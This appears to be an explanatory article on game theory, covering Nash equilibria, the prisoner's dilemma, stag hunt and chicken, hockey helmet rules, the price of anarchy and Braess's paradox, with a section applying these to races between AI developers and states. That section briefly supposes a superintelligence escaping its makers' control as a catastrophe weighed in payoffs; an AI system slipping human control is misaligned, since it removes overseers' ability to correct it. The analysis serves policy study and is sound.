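# Why a Nash equilibrium can be bad for everyone, and how to make safe conduct a stable one

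## Nash equilibrium and what it does not promise

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The mathematician John Nash defined the idea in 1950 and shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics for it. Economists now use it to study markets, auctions and bargaining, and other social scientists apply it to arms races and environmental damage.

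A Nash equilibrium is stable in the sense that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but it isn't necessarily good for the players. In some games, the only equilibrium leaves every player worse off than another available outcome would, and the players reach it without anyone making a mistake.

### Two firms, Safe or Fast

A game consists of players, strategies and payoffs. The players are the decision-makers, such as people, firms or governments. A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game. If a player acts only once, the plan is a single choice, and in a longer game it lists what the player will do in every situation that could come up. Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, credits John von Neumann with fully developing this idea in 1928. Because a strategy covers the whole game, a theory of independent, simultaneous choices can also cover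 games that last many rounds. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome, all things considered, and it need not represent money.

Suppose two firms, A and B, are developing the same kind of product. Each must choose between Safe, which means finishing its tests before release, and Fast, which means skipping most of them. They choose once, at the same time, and no contract binds them. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

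| | B is Safe | B is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is Safe | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A is Fast | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The standard letters for these payoffs are T (5) for being Fast against a Safe rival, R (3) when both are Safe, P (1) when both are Fast, and S (0) for being Safe against a Fast rival.

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B is Safe, A gets 3 from Safe and 5 from Fast, so Fast is A's best response. If B is Fast, A gets 0 from Safe and 1 from Fast, so Fast is again the best response. A choice that is best whatever the others do is called dominant, and Fast is dominant for A and, by symmetry, for B. Neither firm needs to guess what the other will do, or even know the other's payoffs, to find its best choice.

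Many games have no dominant choice. In those games, you can find an equilibrium by checking each cell to see whether either player would want to move.

- Both Safe (3, 3): A would rather be Fast and get 5. Not an equilibrium.
- A Fast, B Safe (5, 0): A is content, but B would rather be Fast and get 1. Not an equilibrium.
- A Safe, B Fast (0, 5): the same with the roles exchanged. Not an equilibrium.
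- Both Fast (1, 1): a firm that moved alone to Safe would fall to 0. This is an equilibrium, and the only one.

An outcome is Pareto-dominated when another feasible outcome is better for at least one player and worse for none. Each firm gets 3 if both play Safe and 1 if both play Fast, so both Fast is Pareto-dominated. The other three cells are not, because moving from any of them to another cell makes at least one firm worse off. Both Fast is also the only cell that neither firm would leave on its own, even though both would agree to leave it together.

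The reason is an externality, the effect of one player's choice on another's payoff. If B plays Safe, A gains 2 by switching from Safe to Fast, and B loses 3. If B plays Fast, A gains 1 from the same switch, and B loses 4. B loses more than A gains both times, but A considers only its own gain. B reasons the same way, so each bears a loss that the other ignored.

Game theorists call any game with T > R > P > S a prisoner's dilemma. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, saw such payoffs on a blackboard at the RAND Corporation, where Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had used them in an experiment in January 1950. He made up a story to explain them to psychologists at Stanford. *Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?* (Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García, 2014) quotes his handout, in which the police hold two men separately. If only one confesses, he earns a reward of 1 and his partner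 pays a fine of 2. If both confess, each pays a fine of 1, and if neither does, both go free.

The problem can arise even when players are unselfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) says that members of a group who rationally pursue any goals, even generous ones, may all achieve less than if they had not done so. But changing the order of the payoffs can produce a different game, such as the stag hunt, in which both firms choosing Safe is an equilibrium, as is both choosing Fast, or chicken, in which each firm wants to be Fast only if the other is Safe.

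### What Nash proved

Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every finite game (one with finitely many players, each with finitely many strategies) has at least one equilibrium. The theorem holds only if players may use mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each available choice.

An inspection game shows why mixed strategies are needed. A firm gets 0 if it complies. If it cheats, it gets 1 when the inspector stays away and −4 when the inspector audits. The inspector loses 1 by auditing and 3 if a violation goes undetected. No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the firm complies, the inspector stops auditing; the firm then cheats, the inspector audits, and the firm goes back to complying. In equilibrium, each side randomizes so that the other is indifferent between its two options. An audit probability of 1/5 gives cheating an expected payoff of 4/5 ×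 1 − 1/5 × 4 = 0, the same as complying. A cheating probability of 1/3 gives the inspector an expected loss of 1/3 × 3 = 1 from staying away, the same as from auditing. The firm therefore expects 0 and the inspector −1. This outcome is Pareto-dominated too, because compliance without audits would raise the inspector's payoff to 0 and leave the firm's at 0.

The proof in *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) uses a rule that adjusts any set of strategies. For each choice open to a player, the rule takes the amount the player would gain by switching to it while the others keep their strategies, or zero if the player would not gain. It adds this amount to the probability of that choice, then divides by 1 plus the sum of the player's gains, so that the probabilities again sum to 1. For example, when both firms play Safe, each would gain 2 by switching to Fast, so the rule changes each firm's strategy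 from certain Safe to Safe with probability 1/3 and Fast with probability 2/3. When both play Fast, neither would gain by switching, so the rule changes nothing. Nash showed that the sets of strategies that the rule leaves unchanged are exactly the equilibria. Because the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, guarantees that it leaves at least one set of strategies unchanged, so at least one equilibrium exists.

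Nash proved that an equilibrium exists, but did not claim that it is unique or good for the players. His 1950 note ends with the remark that any two equilibria of a two-person zero-sum game give the players the same expected payoffs, but that this need not happen in general. In one example from the 1951 paper, two players can get 1 each, but the only equilibrium gives them −1 each. If only one of them makes the choice that would give both players 1, that player gets −10 and the other gets 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Nash printed it without comment. Another of his examples has two equilibria, one worth 1 to each player and one worth 0. In that game the players need only move from the worse equilibrium to the better one, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the better outcome is not stable even once they have reached it.

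Nash also assumed that each player acts independently, without communication or collaboration, but those conditions can change. Where courts enforce contracts, players can also choose to sign one, which changes the game. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, describe an equilibrium as, among other things, a self-enforcing agreement, one that each party wants to keep if the others keep it. They also suggest testing for an equilibrium by asking whether any player would want to reconsider if all of them announced their strategies at once. A pact to be Safe fails that test because each firm, on hearing that the other will be Safe, would switch to Fast, so something outside the pact must give the firms a reason to keep it.

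Myerson argues that assuming perfectly rational players helps an analyst find the faults in an institution, even though real people reason less well. If the players in a model do badly and are also foolish, the analyst cannot tell whether to reform the institution or educate the people in it. But if players who understand their situation and pursue their own welfare still do badly, the institution is at fault, because education could not help them. This seems a good reason to study equilibria, though it does not make them reliable forecasts. Holt and Roth note that people in prisoner's dilemma experiments often manage some cooperation but find it hard to maintain.

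### Four different complaints

People who call an equilibrium bad may mean any of four things, and the remedies differ.

| Complaint | Both Fast in the example | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| A player gets less than its own best outcome | 1, where 5 is the most a firm could get | Almost every game; no fault by itself |
| All the players get less than they could together | 1, 1 where 3, 3 is feasible | Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts; the case for agreements and repeated dealings |
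| The total is lower than it could be | 2 where 6 is feasible | The price of anarchy, which compares the best total with that of the worst equilibrium; the case for tolls |
| People outside the game suffer harm | The payoffs of A and B cannot settle it | The case for liability to the public; the case against cartels |

The first complaint applies even when both firms choose Safe, because each gets 3 and would have preferred 5. A's best outcome is B's worst, so no outcome gives both firms 5.

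In the example, the outcome is worse for every player and also has a low total payoff, but an outcome can have a low total without being worse for everyone. Suppose a railway earns 1 from an extra train whose sparks burn 3 worth of a farmer's crops. The railway runs the train, so the total is −2 when it could have been 0. If the only alternative is to cancel the train, this outcome is not Pareto-dominated, because the railway would lose by cancelling. But if the farmer can pay the railway 2 to cancel, the railway gets 2 instead of 1 and the farmer loses 2 instead of 3, so running the train is Pareto-dominated. Whether an outcome with a low total is Pareto-dominated can therefore depend on whether the players can pay each other. Adding the players' payoffs also assumes that a unit means the same to both. Pareto comparisons avoid this assumption, which Nash thought unnecessarily restrictive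 for a general theory.

Even when both firms choose Safe, their total payoff may not be the highest possible. If T were 7 and the other payoffs stayed the same, one firm choosing Fast and the other Safe would yield a total of 7, more than the 6 from both choosing Safe. Both Safe has the highest total only if R is at least the average of T and S, a condition that some writers include in the definition of a prisoner's dilemma. The running example meets this condition, since R is 3 and the average of T and S is 2.5.

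Outsiders are easiest to overlook when an equilibrium really is bad for the players, but they may have good reason to forbid an agreement that would get the players out of it. Augustin Cournot, a French economist, analysed competition among a few sellers in 1838, using what Myerson recognises as the method of Nash equilibrium. Suppose two sellers have no costs and face a price of 12 minus the total quantity they sell. In equilibrium each sells 4 units at a price of 4 and earns 16. If they agreed to sell 3 each, the price would be 6 and each would earn 18, so for the sellers the equilibrium is Pareto-dominated. But the buyers' gain, the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay, would fall from 32 to 18. The sellers would gain 4 in total, while the buyers would lose 14.

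### Zero-sum games and competitive markets

In a zero-sum game the payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so whatever one side wins the other loses. Since every outcome has the same total payoff, none can be Pareto-dominated. An outcome that was better for one player and worse for none would have a larger total.

The two firms become such a case if each cares only about its lead over the other. Each firm's payoff is then its original payoff minus its rival's, which is 0 for both firms when they make the same choice. When they differ, the Fast firm gets 5 and the Safe firm gets −5. Fast is still dominant, but the firms are no longer worse off when both choose it, because neither values the 2 points it gives up. The outcome would still be bad for customers injured by an untested product, because the table does not include their injuries.

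This also helps explain why the problem was noticed so late. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory, largely limited their account of non-cooperative play to two-person zero-sum games, where the problem cannot arise. For larger games, they assumed that players would form coalitions.

Even a trade that would make both parties better off can be a prisoner's dilemma if nothing enforces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bill and Rose, who each own a cap and prefer the other's. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If both hand over their caps, each has 2, and if both keep them, each has 1. If only one hands over a cap, the giver has nothing and the other has 3, so keeping is the dominant strategy. Shops and contract law deal with this by tying delivery to payment, and they do it so well that we seldom notice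 the dilemma.

By the first welfare theorem, a competitive market with enforceable exchange reaches an outcome that is not Pareto-dominated if strong conditions hold. Every trader must be too small to influence prices, which Cournot's two sellers are not. There must be a market for everything people care about. And nobody's conduct may affect others except through prices. The railway fails this last condition because it pays for its coal but not for the crops its sparks burn.

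A firm that takes customers from a rival by charging less harms the rival, but this falls under the exception for effects through prices. The buyers gain what the sellers lose on each unit, so the theorem still holds. The table for Safe and Fast does not show which kind of harm a Fast firm does. B's loss of 3 may be ordinary competition if A's cheaper product has won its customers, but it is an externality that no price reflects if A's untested product has failed and scared buyers away from both firms.

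## Identify which kind of game is being played

A firm may choose Fast because it hopes to get ahead of a Safe rival, or because it fears falling behind a Fast one. A measure that addresses one of these motives can leave the other unchanged, so it helps to know which applies before choosing a measure.

The first step is to list the players, meaning everyone whose choice affects another's payoff. The second is to ask whether each player would choose Fast if it knew the others would be Safe, and whether it would if it knew they would be Fast. The gain from choosing Fast over Safe is called greed (T − R) when the other player is Safe and fear (P − S) when the other is Fast. For the two firms, greed is 5 − 3 = 2 and fear is 1 − 0 = 1.

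| Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Game | Equilibria in fixed choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Prisoner's dilemma | Both Fast |
| Negative | Positive | Stag hunt | Both Safe, and both Fast |
| Positive | Negative | Chicken | One Fast and one Safe, either way round |
| Negative | Negative | No dilemma | Both Safe |

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, retells the stories that the stag hunt and chicken are named after. In the stag hunt, each of two hunters can catch a hare alone or go after a stag, which is worth much more but takes both of them. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants to keep going straight while the other slows down and swerves.

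A prisoner's dilemma requires R to exceed P, as well as positive greed and fear. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used payoffs of T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6 in each round. Greed and fear are both 1.4, so Unsafe is dominant, but two Unsafe players get 2 each, while two Safe players get only 1 each. Game theorists call this game Deadlock. The experiment could become a dilemma only because Unsafe play also built up a risk of ending the race with nothing. If that risk could rise above about 13%, two Safe players could expect to earn more over the whole race than two Unsafe players.

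Players are seldom sure what the others will do. If a firm thinks its rival will play Safe with probability p, its expected gain from playing Fast instead of Safe is p × greed + (1 − p) × fear. In a prisoner's dilemma this gain is positive for every p. In a stag hunt it is negative when p is high enough, and in chicken it is negative when p is low enough.

### A loss that both firms bear

Suppose that an untested product can cause an accident that costs both firms D, perhaps by scaring customers away from the whole industry. The loss is the same whether one firm was Fast or both were. The payoff when both are Safe stays at 3, and every other payoff falls by D. Greed becomes (5 − D) − 3 = 2 − D. Fear remains (1 − D) − (0 − D) = 1, because a firm with a Fast rival bears the loss whatever it does. If D is above 2, the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. With D = 4 the payoffs are:

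| | B is Safe | B is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is Safe | 3, 3 | −4, 1 |
| A is Fast | 1, −4 | −3, −3 |

Both Safe is now an equilibrium, since a firm that switched to Fast would see its payoff drop from 3 to 1. But both Fast is still an equilibrium, since a firm that switched to Safe would see its payoff drop from −3 to −4, and no value of D changes that. A larger D does make each firm more willing to risk being Safe. Safe is the better choice if the probability that the other firm will be Safe is above 1/(D − 1), which is 1/3 when D is 4 and 1/9 when D is 10. A fine on Fast would lower fear as well as greed, because a firm could avoid it by being Safe.

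The result depends on the assumption that a second Fast firm adds nothing to the harm. If each Fast firm instead causes its own accident, each firm loses 2D when both are Fast. Greed is still 2 − D, but fear is now 1 − D. The game is chicken if D is between 1 and 2. If D is above 2, Safe is dominant and the dilemma is gone. Whether a common danger makes rivals careful therefore depends partly on how much the second Fast firm adds to it.

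### More than two players

With more than two players, the others may be all Safe, all Fast or anything in between. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out how to extend the prisoner's dilemma to such cases. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, set four conditions:

1. Everyone has the same two choices and the same payoffs.
2. The same choice is dominant for everyone.
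3. Whichever choice a player makes, that player does better the more of the others take the dominated choice.
4. There is a number k, greater than 1, such that a group of k or more who take the dominated choice do better than if everyone had taken the dominant one, even if nobody outside the group joins them. A group smaller than k does not.

In the terms used for the two firms, k is the size of the smallest group that gains by being Safe while everyone else is Fast. Schelling plotted the payoff from each choice against the number of others who show restraint. Both curves rise, and the curve for the dominant choice is higher throughout. But the right-hand end of the lower curve, where everyone shows restraint, is above the left-hand end of the upper curve, where nobody does.

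Suppose there are eleven firms and the ends of the curves match the payoffs in the original example. A Safe firm gets 0.3 for each other Safe firm, and a Fast firm gets 1 plus 0.4 for each Safe firm.

| Other firms that are Safe | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for Safe | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Payoff for Fast | 1 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3 | 5 |

Fast has a higher payoff than Safe in every column, but if all eleven firms choose Fast, they get only 1 each. If four firms agreed to be Safe, each would have three Safe partners and get 0.9, which is less than they get when everyone chooses Fast. If five agreed, each would get 1.2, so k is 5. The other six would get 3 each by staying Fast, and any of the five could get 2.6 by leaving the group, so the group needs some way to keep its members from leaving.

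Schelling also noticed that a group can be so large that nobody outside it has a reason to follow. In this example, even the smallest worthwhile group is that large. Once five firms have committed to Safe, the six outsiders get 3 each, the same as they would get if all eleven were Safe, so they would gain nothing from a pact of their own.

It also matters how k changes when more players arrive. If shipowners pay for a lighthouse together, a group big enough to spread the cost gains however many others use the light for free. But if enough whalers hunt without limit, no group of the others, whatever its size, can gain by keeping to a quota. The members of a quota therefore need to know how many boats are outside it as well as how many are in it.

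Adding players can change the kind of game. Suppose a Safe firm still gets 0.3 for every other Safe firm, but a Fast firm gets 1 plus only 0.2 for each Safe firm.

- With four firms, all Safe pays 0.9 each and all Fast pays 1, so the firms have no reason to want restraint.
- With eight, all Safe pays 2.1, but a firm that switched to Fast would get 2.4. This is a multi-person prisoner's dilemma.
- With 21, all Safe pays 6 and a firm that switched would get only 5. All Safe is now an equilibrium, as is all Fast, so this is a stag hunt with many players.

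A multi-person dilemma can be a stag hunt with too few players to reach the point where Safe has the higher payoff, which is why Schelling called it a "truncated dual equilibrium". This is possible only where payoffs depend on the number of Safe players and not on their proportion. The payoff curves can also cross the other way, so that Safe has the higher payoff when few others are Safe and Fast has the higher payoff when many are. Some players then choose Safe and others Fast, as in chicken, and all of them would be better off if more were Safe.

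Games with many players have so many variants that Schelling saw little reason to treat the prisoner's dilemma as special among them. He thought it more useful to ask whether people who reached the better outcome would stay there without a contract or some form of compulsion.

### Hockey helmets

The helmets in Schelling's title come from a 1969 *Newsweek* story, which appeared shortly after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a blow with a hockey stick. Most players still didn't wear helmets. The Chicago star Bobby Hull blamed vanity. Many players believed a helmet would make them less effective, and others feared ridicule from opponents. One unnamed player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, "But I don't—because the other guys don't." He said that if the league made them wear helmets, they all would and nobody would mind. Another player, Don Awrey, had seen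 Green's injury and said he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that television viewers in Boston knew he did not.

The usual explanation is a prisoner's dilemma. A 2005 column in the Taipei Times argues that a bareheaded player may see and hear a little better, or intimidate opponents more, but once everyone goes bareheaded the advantage disappears and only the extra danger is left. The column also claims that players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret, though it cites no ballot. Some evidence points the other way. Gray's *NHLers Oppose Mandatory Helmet Rule* describes resistance to the helmet, and Vintage Detroit's *A short, heads-up history of the Hockey helmet* reports that earlier attempts to make headgear compulsory failed and that some players who wore it were called "chicken".

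The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in August 1979, on the 8th according to Hockey Blog in Canada's *Waiving Off Safety* (2020). The rule applied to anyone who signed a first professional contract after 1 June 1979. Players who had signed earlier could go without a helmet if they signed a waiver. The league and the players' association said that 70% of players had worn helmets in the 1978–79 season. Ten years later, only a handful went without, according to The Hockey News' *Helmet holdouts*. Hockey Response's *NHL Helmet Rule* identifies the last of them as Craig MacTavish, who played bareheaded in 1996–97.

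The 70% figure doesn't fit the usual explanation well, because if going bareheaded had been dominant for every player, hardly anyone would have worn a helmet before the rule. Perhaps players differed in how they weighed an injury against an advantage. Or perhaps many of them mainly disliked standing out, which would make the game a stag hunt, because each player would want to do whatever the others did. The unnamed player's remark fits a stag hunt better, since he did not mention any advantage over opponents.

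The older players provide a rough test. They were free to go bareheaded while more and more of their opponents had to wear helmets, so greed, if it was the motive, should have kept them bareheaded. Hockey Blog in Canada reports that the vast majority of those who signed waivers wore a helmet at some point in their careers. This is weak evidence, though, because some players may have signed without intending to go bareheaded. Wayne Gretzky signed a waiver and never played without a helmet.

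The rule may also have changed the payoffs. Schelling observed that a player who chooses to wear a helmet can look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing a batting helmet that the league requires.

We could better identify the game by asking each player whether he would take his helmet off if he knew that all the others would keep theirs on. Even a reliable secret ballot on the helmet rule would not distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt, because players in both games prefer everyone in helmets to everyone without, and so would vote for the rule.

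### What a wrong diagnosis costs

An adviser who mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt may try to build trust, which can strengthen the incentive to choose Fast. In the original example, Fast beats Safe by 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, where p is the probability A assigns to B being Safe. A's gain from choosing Fast therefore doubles from 1 to 2 if A goes from certainty that B will be Fast to certainty that B will be Safe. More trust can also lead a firm to switch from Safe to Fast in chicken. If both firms got −2 when both were Fast, each would choose Safe only while it thought the chance of a Safe rival was below 1/2. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list trust among the things that help AI companies cooperate, but make an exception for games of this kind.

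The opposite mistake, treating a stag hunt as a prisoner's dilemma, leads people to demand more enforcement than they need, and perhaps to give up when they cannot get it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) identifies this mistake in the debate over artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. People who have a prisoner's dilemma in mind expect a state to cheat on a treaty whenever it can, so they think verification would have to be extremely reliable. In a stag hunt, a state that wants the treaty to hold only needs enough confidence that the other side is keeping to it.

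How confident a state must be that the other will hold back depends on the payoffs, and Katzke and Futerman's examples differ widely. Their payoff table is a stag hunt with T = 2, R = 10, P = 1 and S = 0, if the second number in each cell belongs to the row player. (If the first number does, as is usual, restraint is dominant.) With the stag hunt payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that the other will.

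They also imagine the United States on the verge of building superintelligence. If it goes ahead, there is a 10% chance that it loses control of the system. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds superintelligence, which the United States considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build one. In both examples, a state would hold back if it were certain that the other would too. But fairly poor verification might be enough for the payoffs in the table, while the American example requires much better verification.

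When it is unclear whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, preparing for a prisoner's dilemma is safer. Askell and colleagues point out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but a change that solves a stag hunt may not solve a prisoner's dilemma. The drawback is that the players may set up enforcement they did not need.

### Which game do AI developers play?

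Askell and colleagues, then at OpenAI, argued that competition could lead AI companies to spend less on safety than they would like. They assumed that coming first brings at least a moderate advantage, but admitted this might be false, since later entrants do better in many markets. They left open whether AI development is a collective action problem. Their definition of such a problem includes both stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas, because it only requires each company to prefer cutting safety given what it expects the others to do.

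Besides trust, they named four things that make cooperation more likely, each corresponding to one of the payoffs. A higher R or a lower T reduces greed, and a higher S or a lower P reduces fear. They described the lower P as a "shared downside", but a shared loss doesn't reduce fear if it lowers S by the same amount, as with the accident that lowered both firms' payoffs by D.

Later writers have mostly discussed states, and they disagree about what racing would bring.

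| Reading | What it assumes about the payoffs |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Winning against a rival that holds back is worth the danger, and losing to a rival that races is worse than racing too |
| Stag hunt | Winning is not worth the danger if the rival holds back, but losing to a rival that races is still worse than racing too |
| Chicken | Winning is worth the danger if the rival holds back, but a second racer adds so much danger that it is better to let the rival win |

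Abraham, Kavner and Moon use the first reading in the title of their report for RAND, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) find that the case for racing assumes the same payoffs, which they reject. They argue that haste raises several risks, that the prize may be smaller than supporters of racing believe, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. Modelling this effect on rivals requires a game with more than one move, because players who choose at the same time cannot react to each other.

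The popular argument for racing doesn't show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma either. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, sums it up as the claim that if we don't build it, they will. This is an argument from fear, and fear is positive in a stag hunt too. Establishing a prisoner's dilemma would also require arguing that we should build it even if they won't.

Katzke and Futerman deny this. People who favour a race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system that powerful would also give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished, would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and would give a few people at home enormous power. A state that understood this would not build one if it were confident that nobody else would. The argument seems strongest against those who expect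 a decisive advantage. Someone who expects a smaller advantage can also expect smaller dangers, in which case greed could be either positive or negative.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, makes the type of game depend on C, the harm from losing control of a superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. It assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner has raced. If two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little technological uncertainty, its formulas give a prisoner's dilemma when C is below about 1.6 and a stag hunt when C is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, pausing is best whatever the other state does. Fear can disappear in this model because a state that pauses still has some chance of winning, and its win would be safe. If one state is ahead, it may prefer to pause while the one behind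 still prefers to race, so with unequal players you have to work out greed and fear separately for each.

In other models, the outcome also depends on the size of the danger. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation. In the two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, both racing and restraint are equilibria when it is intermediate, and restraint is the only equilibrium when it is high. Much of the disagreement about which game is being played is therefore disagreement about how dangerous the technology is. Since players act on what they believe, two developers with the same prospects could be in different games.

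Public statements are little help in finding out what developers believe. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower development of AI capabilities, and that the leaders of several rival firms soon voiced support. If they meant it, they prefer joint restraint to a joint race, like a hockey player who votes for a helmet rule. But players have that preference in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. It would be more informative to see what a firm does when it has good reason to think its rivals have already slowed down.

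## Measure how much the equilibrium loses

If you know which game is being played, you can tell whether all the players could do better, but not by how much. The amount matters because remedies cost money. For example, it isn't worth hiring inspectors to recover a loss of 1%.

### Three yardsticks

The first step is to check whether the equilibrium is Pareto-dominated. The two firms' equilibrium is, because both prefer a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1. This check gives only a yes or no, so the next step is to measure the loss.

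The price of anarchy is the best possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. For the two firms it is 6/2 = 3. When lower totals are better, as with travel times, the equilibrium total is divided by the best possible total instead, so that 1 still means no loss and a higher number is still worse. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. The firms have only one equilibrium, so their price of stability is also 3. Quattropani and Scarsini (2020), in *Efficiency of Equilibria in Games with Random Payoffs*, credit the first ratio to Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou in 1999 and the second to Schulz and Stier Moses in 2003.

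Here are both ratios for three of the games in the last section, counting only equilibria in fixed choices.

| Game | T, R, P, S | Best total | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 2, 3, 1, 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Chicken | 5, 3, −2, 0 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

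The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt have the same price of anarchy, but they need different remedies. A large gap between the two ratios, as in the stag hunt, means that a good equilibrium already exists and the players only have to reach it. If both ratios are high, every stable outcome is bad, and the designer has to change the game. Even an adviser who privately recommends a choice to each player can't help in the prisoner's dilemma. *Efficiency of Classical and Quantum Games Equilibria*, which uses the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, finds that the only recommendation both players would follow is to play Fast.

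The measures can give different results, as they do in Chicken. The outcome in which one firm gets 5 and the other 0 is not Pareto-dominated, but its total is 1 less than the best possible total. Chicken also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each firm plays Safe with probability 1/2 and expects 1.5. If this equilibrium is included, the price of anarchy is 6/3 = 2, so anyone who quotes the figure should say which equilibria it covers.

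Both ratios also depend on where zero is. If we add 10 to every payoff in the original table, perhaps because each firm has another profitable product, no best response changes and the firms still lose 4 between them, but the price of anarchy falls from 3 to 26/22, or about 1.18. In the stag hunt with an accident that cost each firm 4, each firm got −3 when both were Fast, so the ratio would be −1, which is meaningless. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, object to the price of anarchy partly on these grounds. The ratio is most useful where zero has a plain meaning, as zero minutes does, and even there the loss itself is worth reporting too.

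### Pigou's roads and Braess's paradox

Much of the work on these ratios concerns traffic. The simplest example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Two roads join two towns. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow one takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, so in equilibrium everybody uses it and takes an hour. If the drivers split evenly, half would take an hour and half 30 minutes, an average of 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3.

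The even split barely Pareto-dominates the equilibrium, since half the drivers save 30 minutes and the other half save nothing. Any driver on the wide road could save almost half an hour by switching back, so the split won't last unless something stops drivers from switching. If drivers took turns on the two roads, everyone's average would fall to 45 minutes.

The loss comes from an externality. A driver who joins the narrow road spends x hours on it and adds a total of x hours to the journeys of the drivers already there. Drivers count only their own x hours, so they keep joining until x = 1. Total travel time is lowest when 2x = 1, or x = 1/2. A toll can charge drivers for the x hours they add to other people's journeys.

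The mathematician Dietrich Braess found a stranger case in 1968. In the usual version, 4,000 drivers go from Start to End by one of two routes. Each route has a stretch that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow stretch that takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it. The narrow stretch comes first on one route and last on the other. In equilibrium, 2,000 drivers take each route, and each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

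Now suppose somebody connects the end of the first narrow stretch to the beginning of the second with a link so short that it takes no time to drive. A narrow stretch takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 drivers on it, so it is always faster than a 45-minute stretch. Everyone therefore drives along both narrow stretches, and each journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would take 85 minutes.

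Using the link is each driver's dominant strategy, but all of them would be better off if none used it, so the new road has created a prisoner's dilemma with 4,000 players. A planner would still make some use of the link. Sending 500 drivers across it and 1,750 along each old route gives the lowest average time, 64.7 minutes, which is 19 seconds less than the 65 minutes each trip took before the link. In equilibrium every trip takes 80 minutes, 15 more than before. The price of anarchy is therefore 80/64.7, or about 1.24, up from 1 before the link.

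Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002) that, under certain assumptions, no road network of any size or layout does worse than Pigou's 4/3. The delay on every road must have the form ax + b, where x is the traffic on that road and neither a nor b is negative. There must be so many drivers that no single one makes a noticeable difference. The number of drivers making each journey is fixed, and everyone takes a quickest route.

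To prove the bound, let x be the traffic on a road in equilibrium and y the traffic on the same road under some other plan.

1. In equilibrium every driver is on a quickest route. If the delays stayed frozen at their equilibrium values, switching to the other plan could not lower the total. So the sum of x(ax + b) over all the roads is no more than the sum of y(ax + b).
2. On each road, y(ax + b) equals y(ay + b) + ay(x − y). The first part is the road's true cost under the other plan. The second is at most ax²/4, because y(x − y) is largest when y is half of x.
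3. Since b is not negative, ax²/4 is at most a quarter of x(ax + b), the road's cost in equilibrium.
4. Adding up the roads, the equilibrium total is at most the other plan's total plus a quarter of itself. Three quarters of the equilibrium total is therefore no more than the other plan's total, which gives the ratio of 4/3.

The limit rises to 5/2 if there are only a few drivers, each large enough to affect the traffic. It also rises if delays grow faster than a straight line. For example, with a delay of x⁴ on Pigou's narrow road, the ratio is 2.15.

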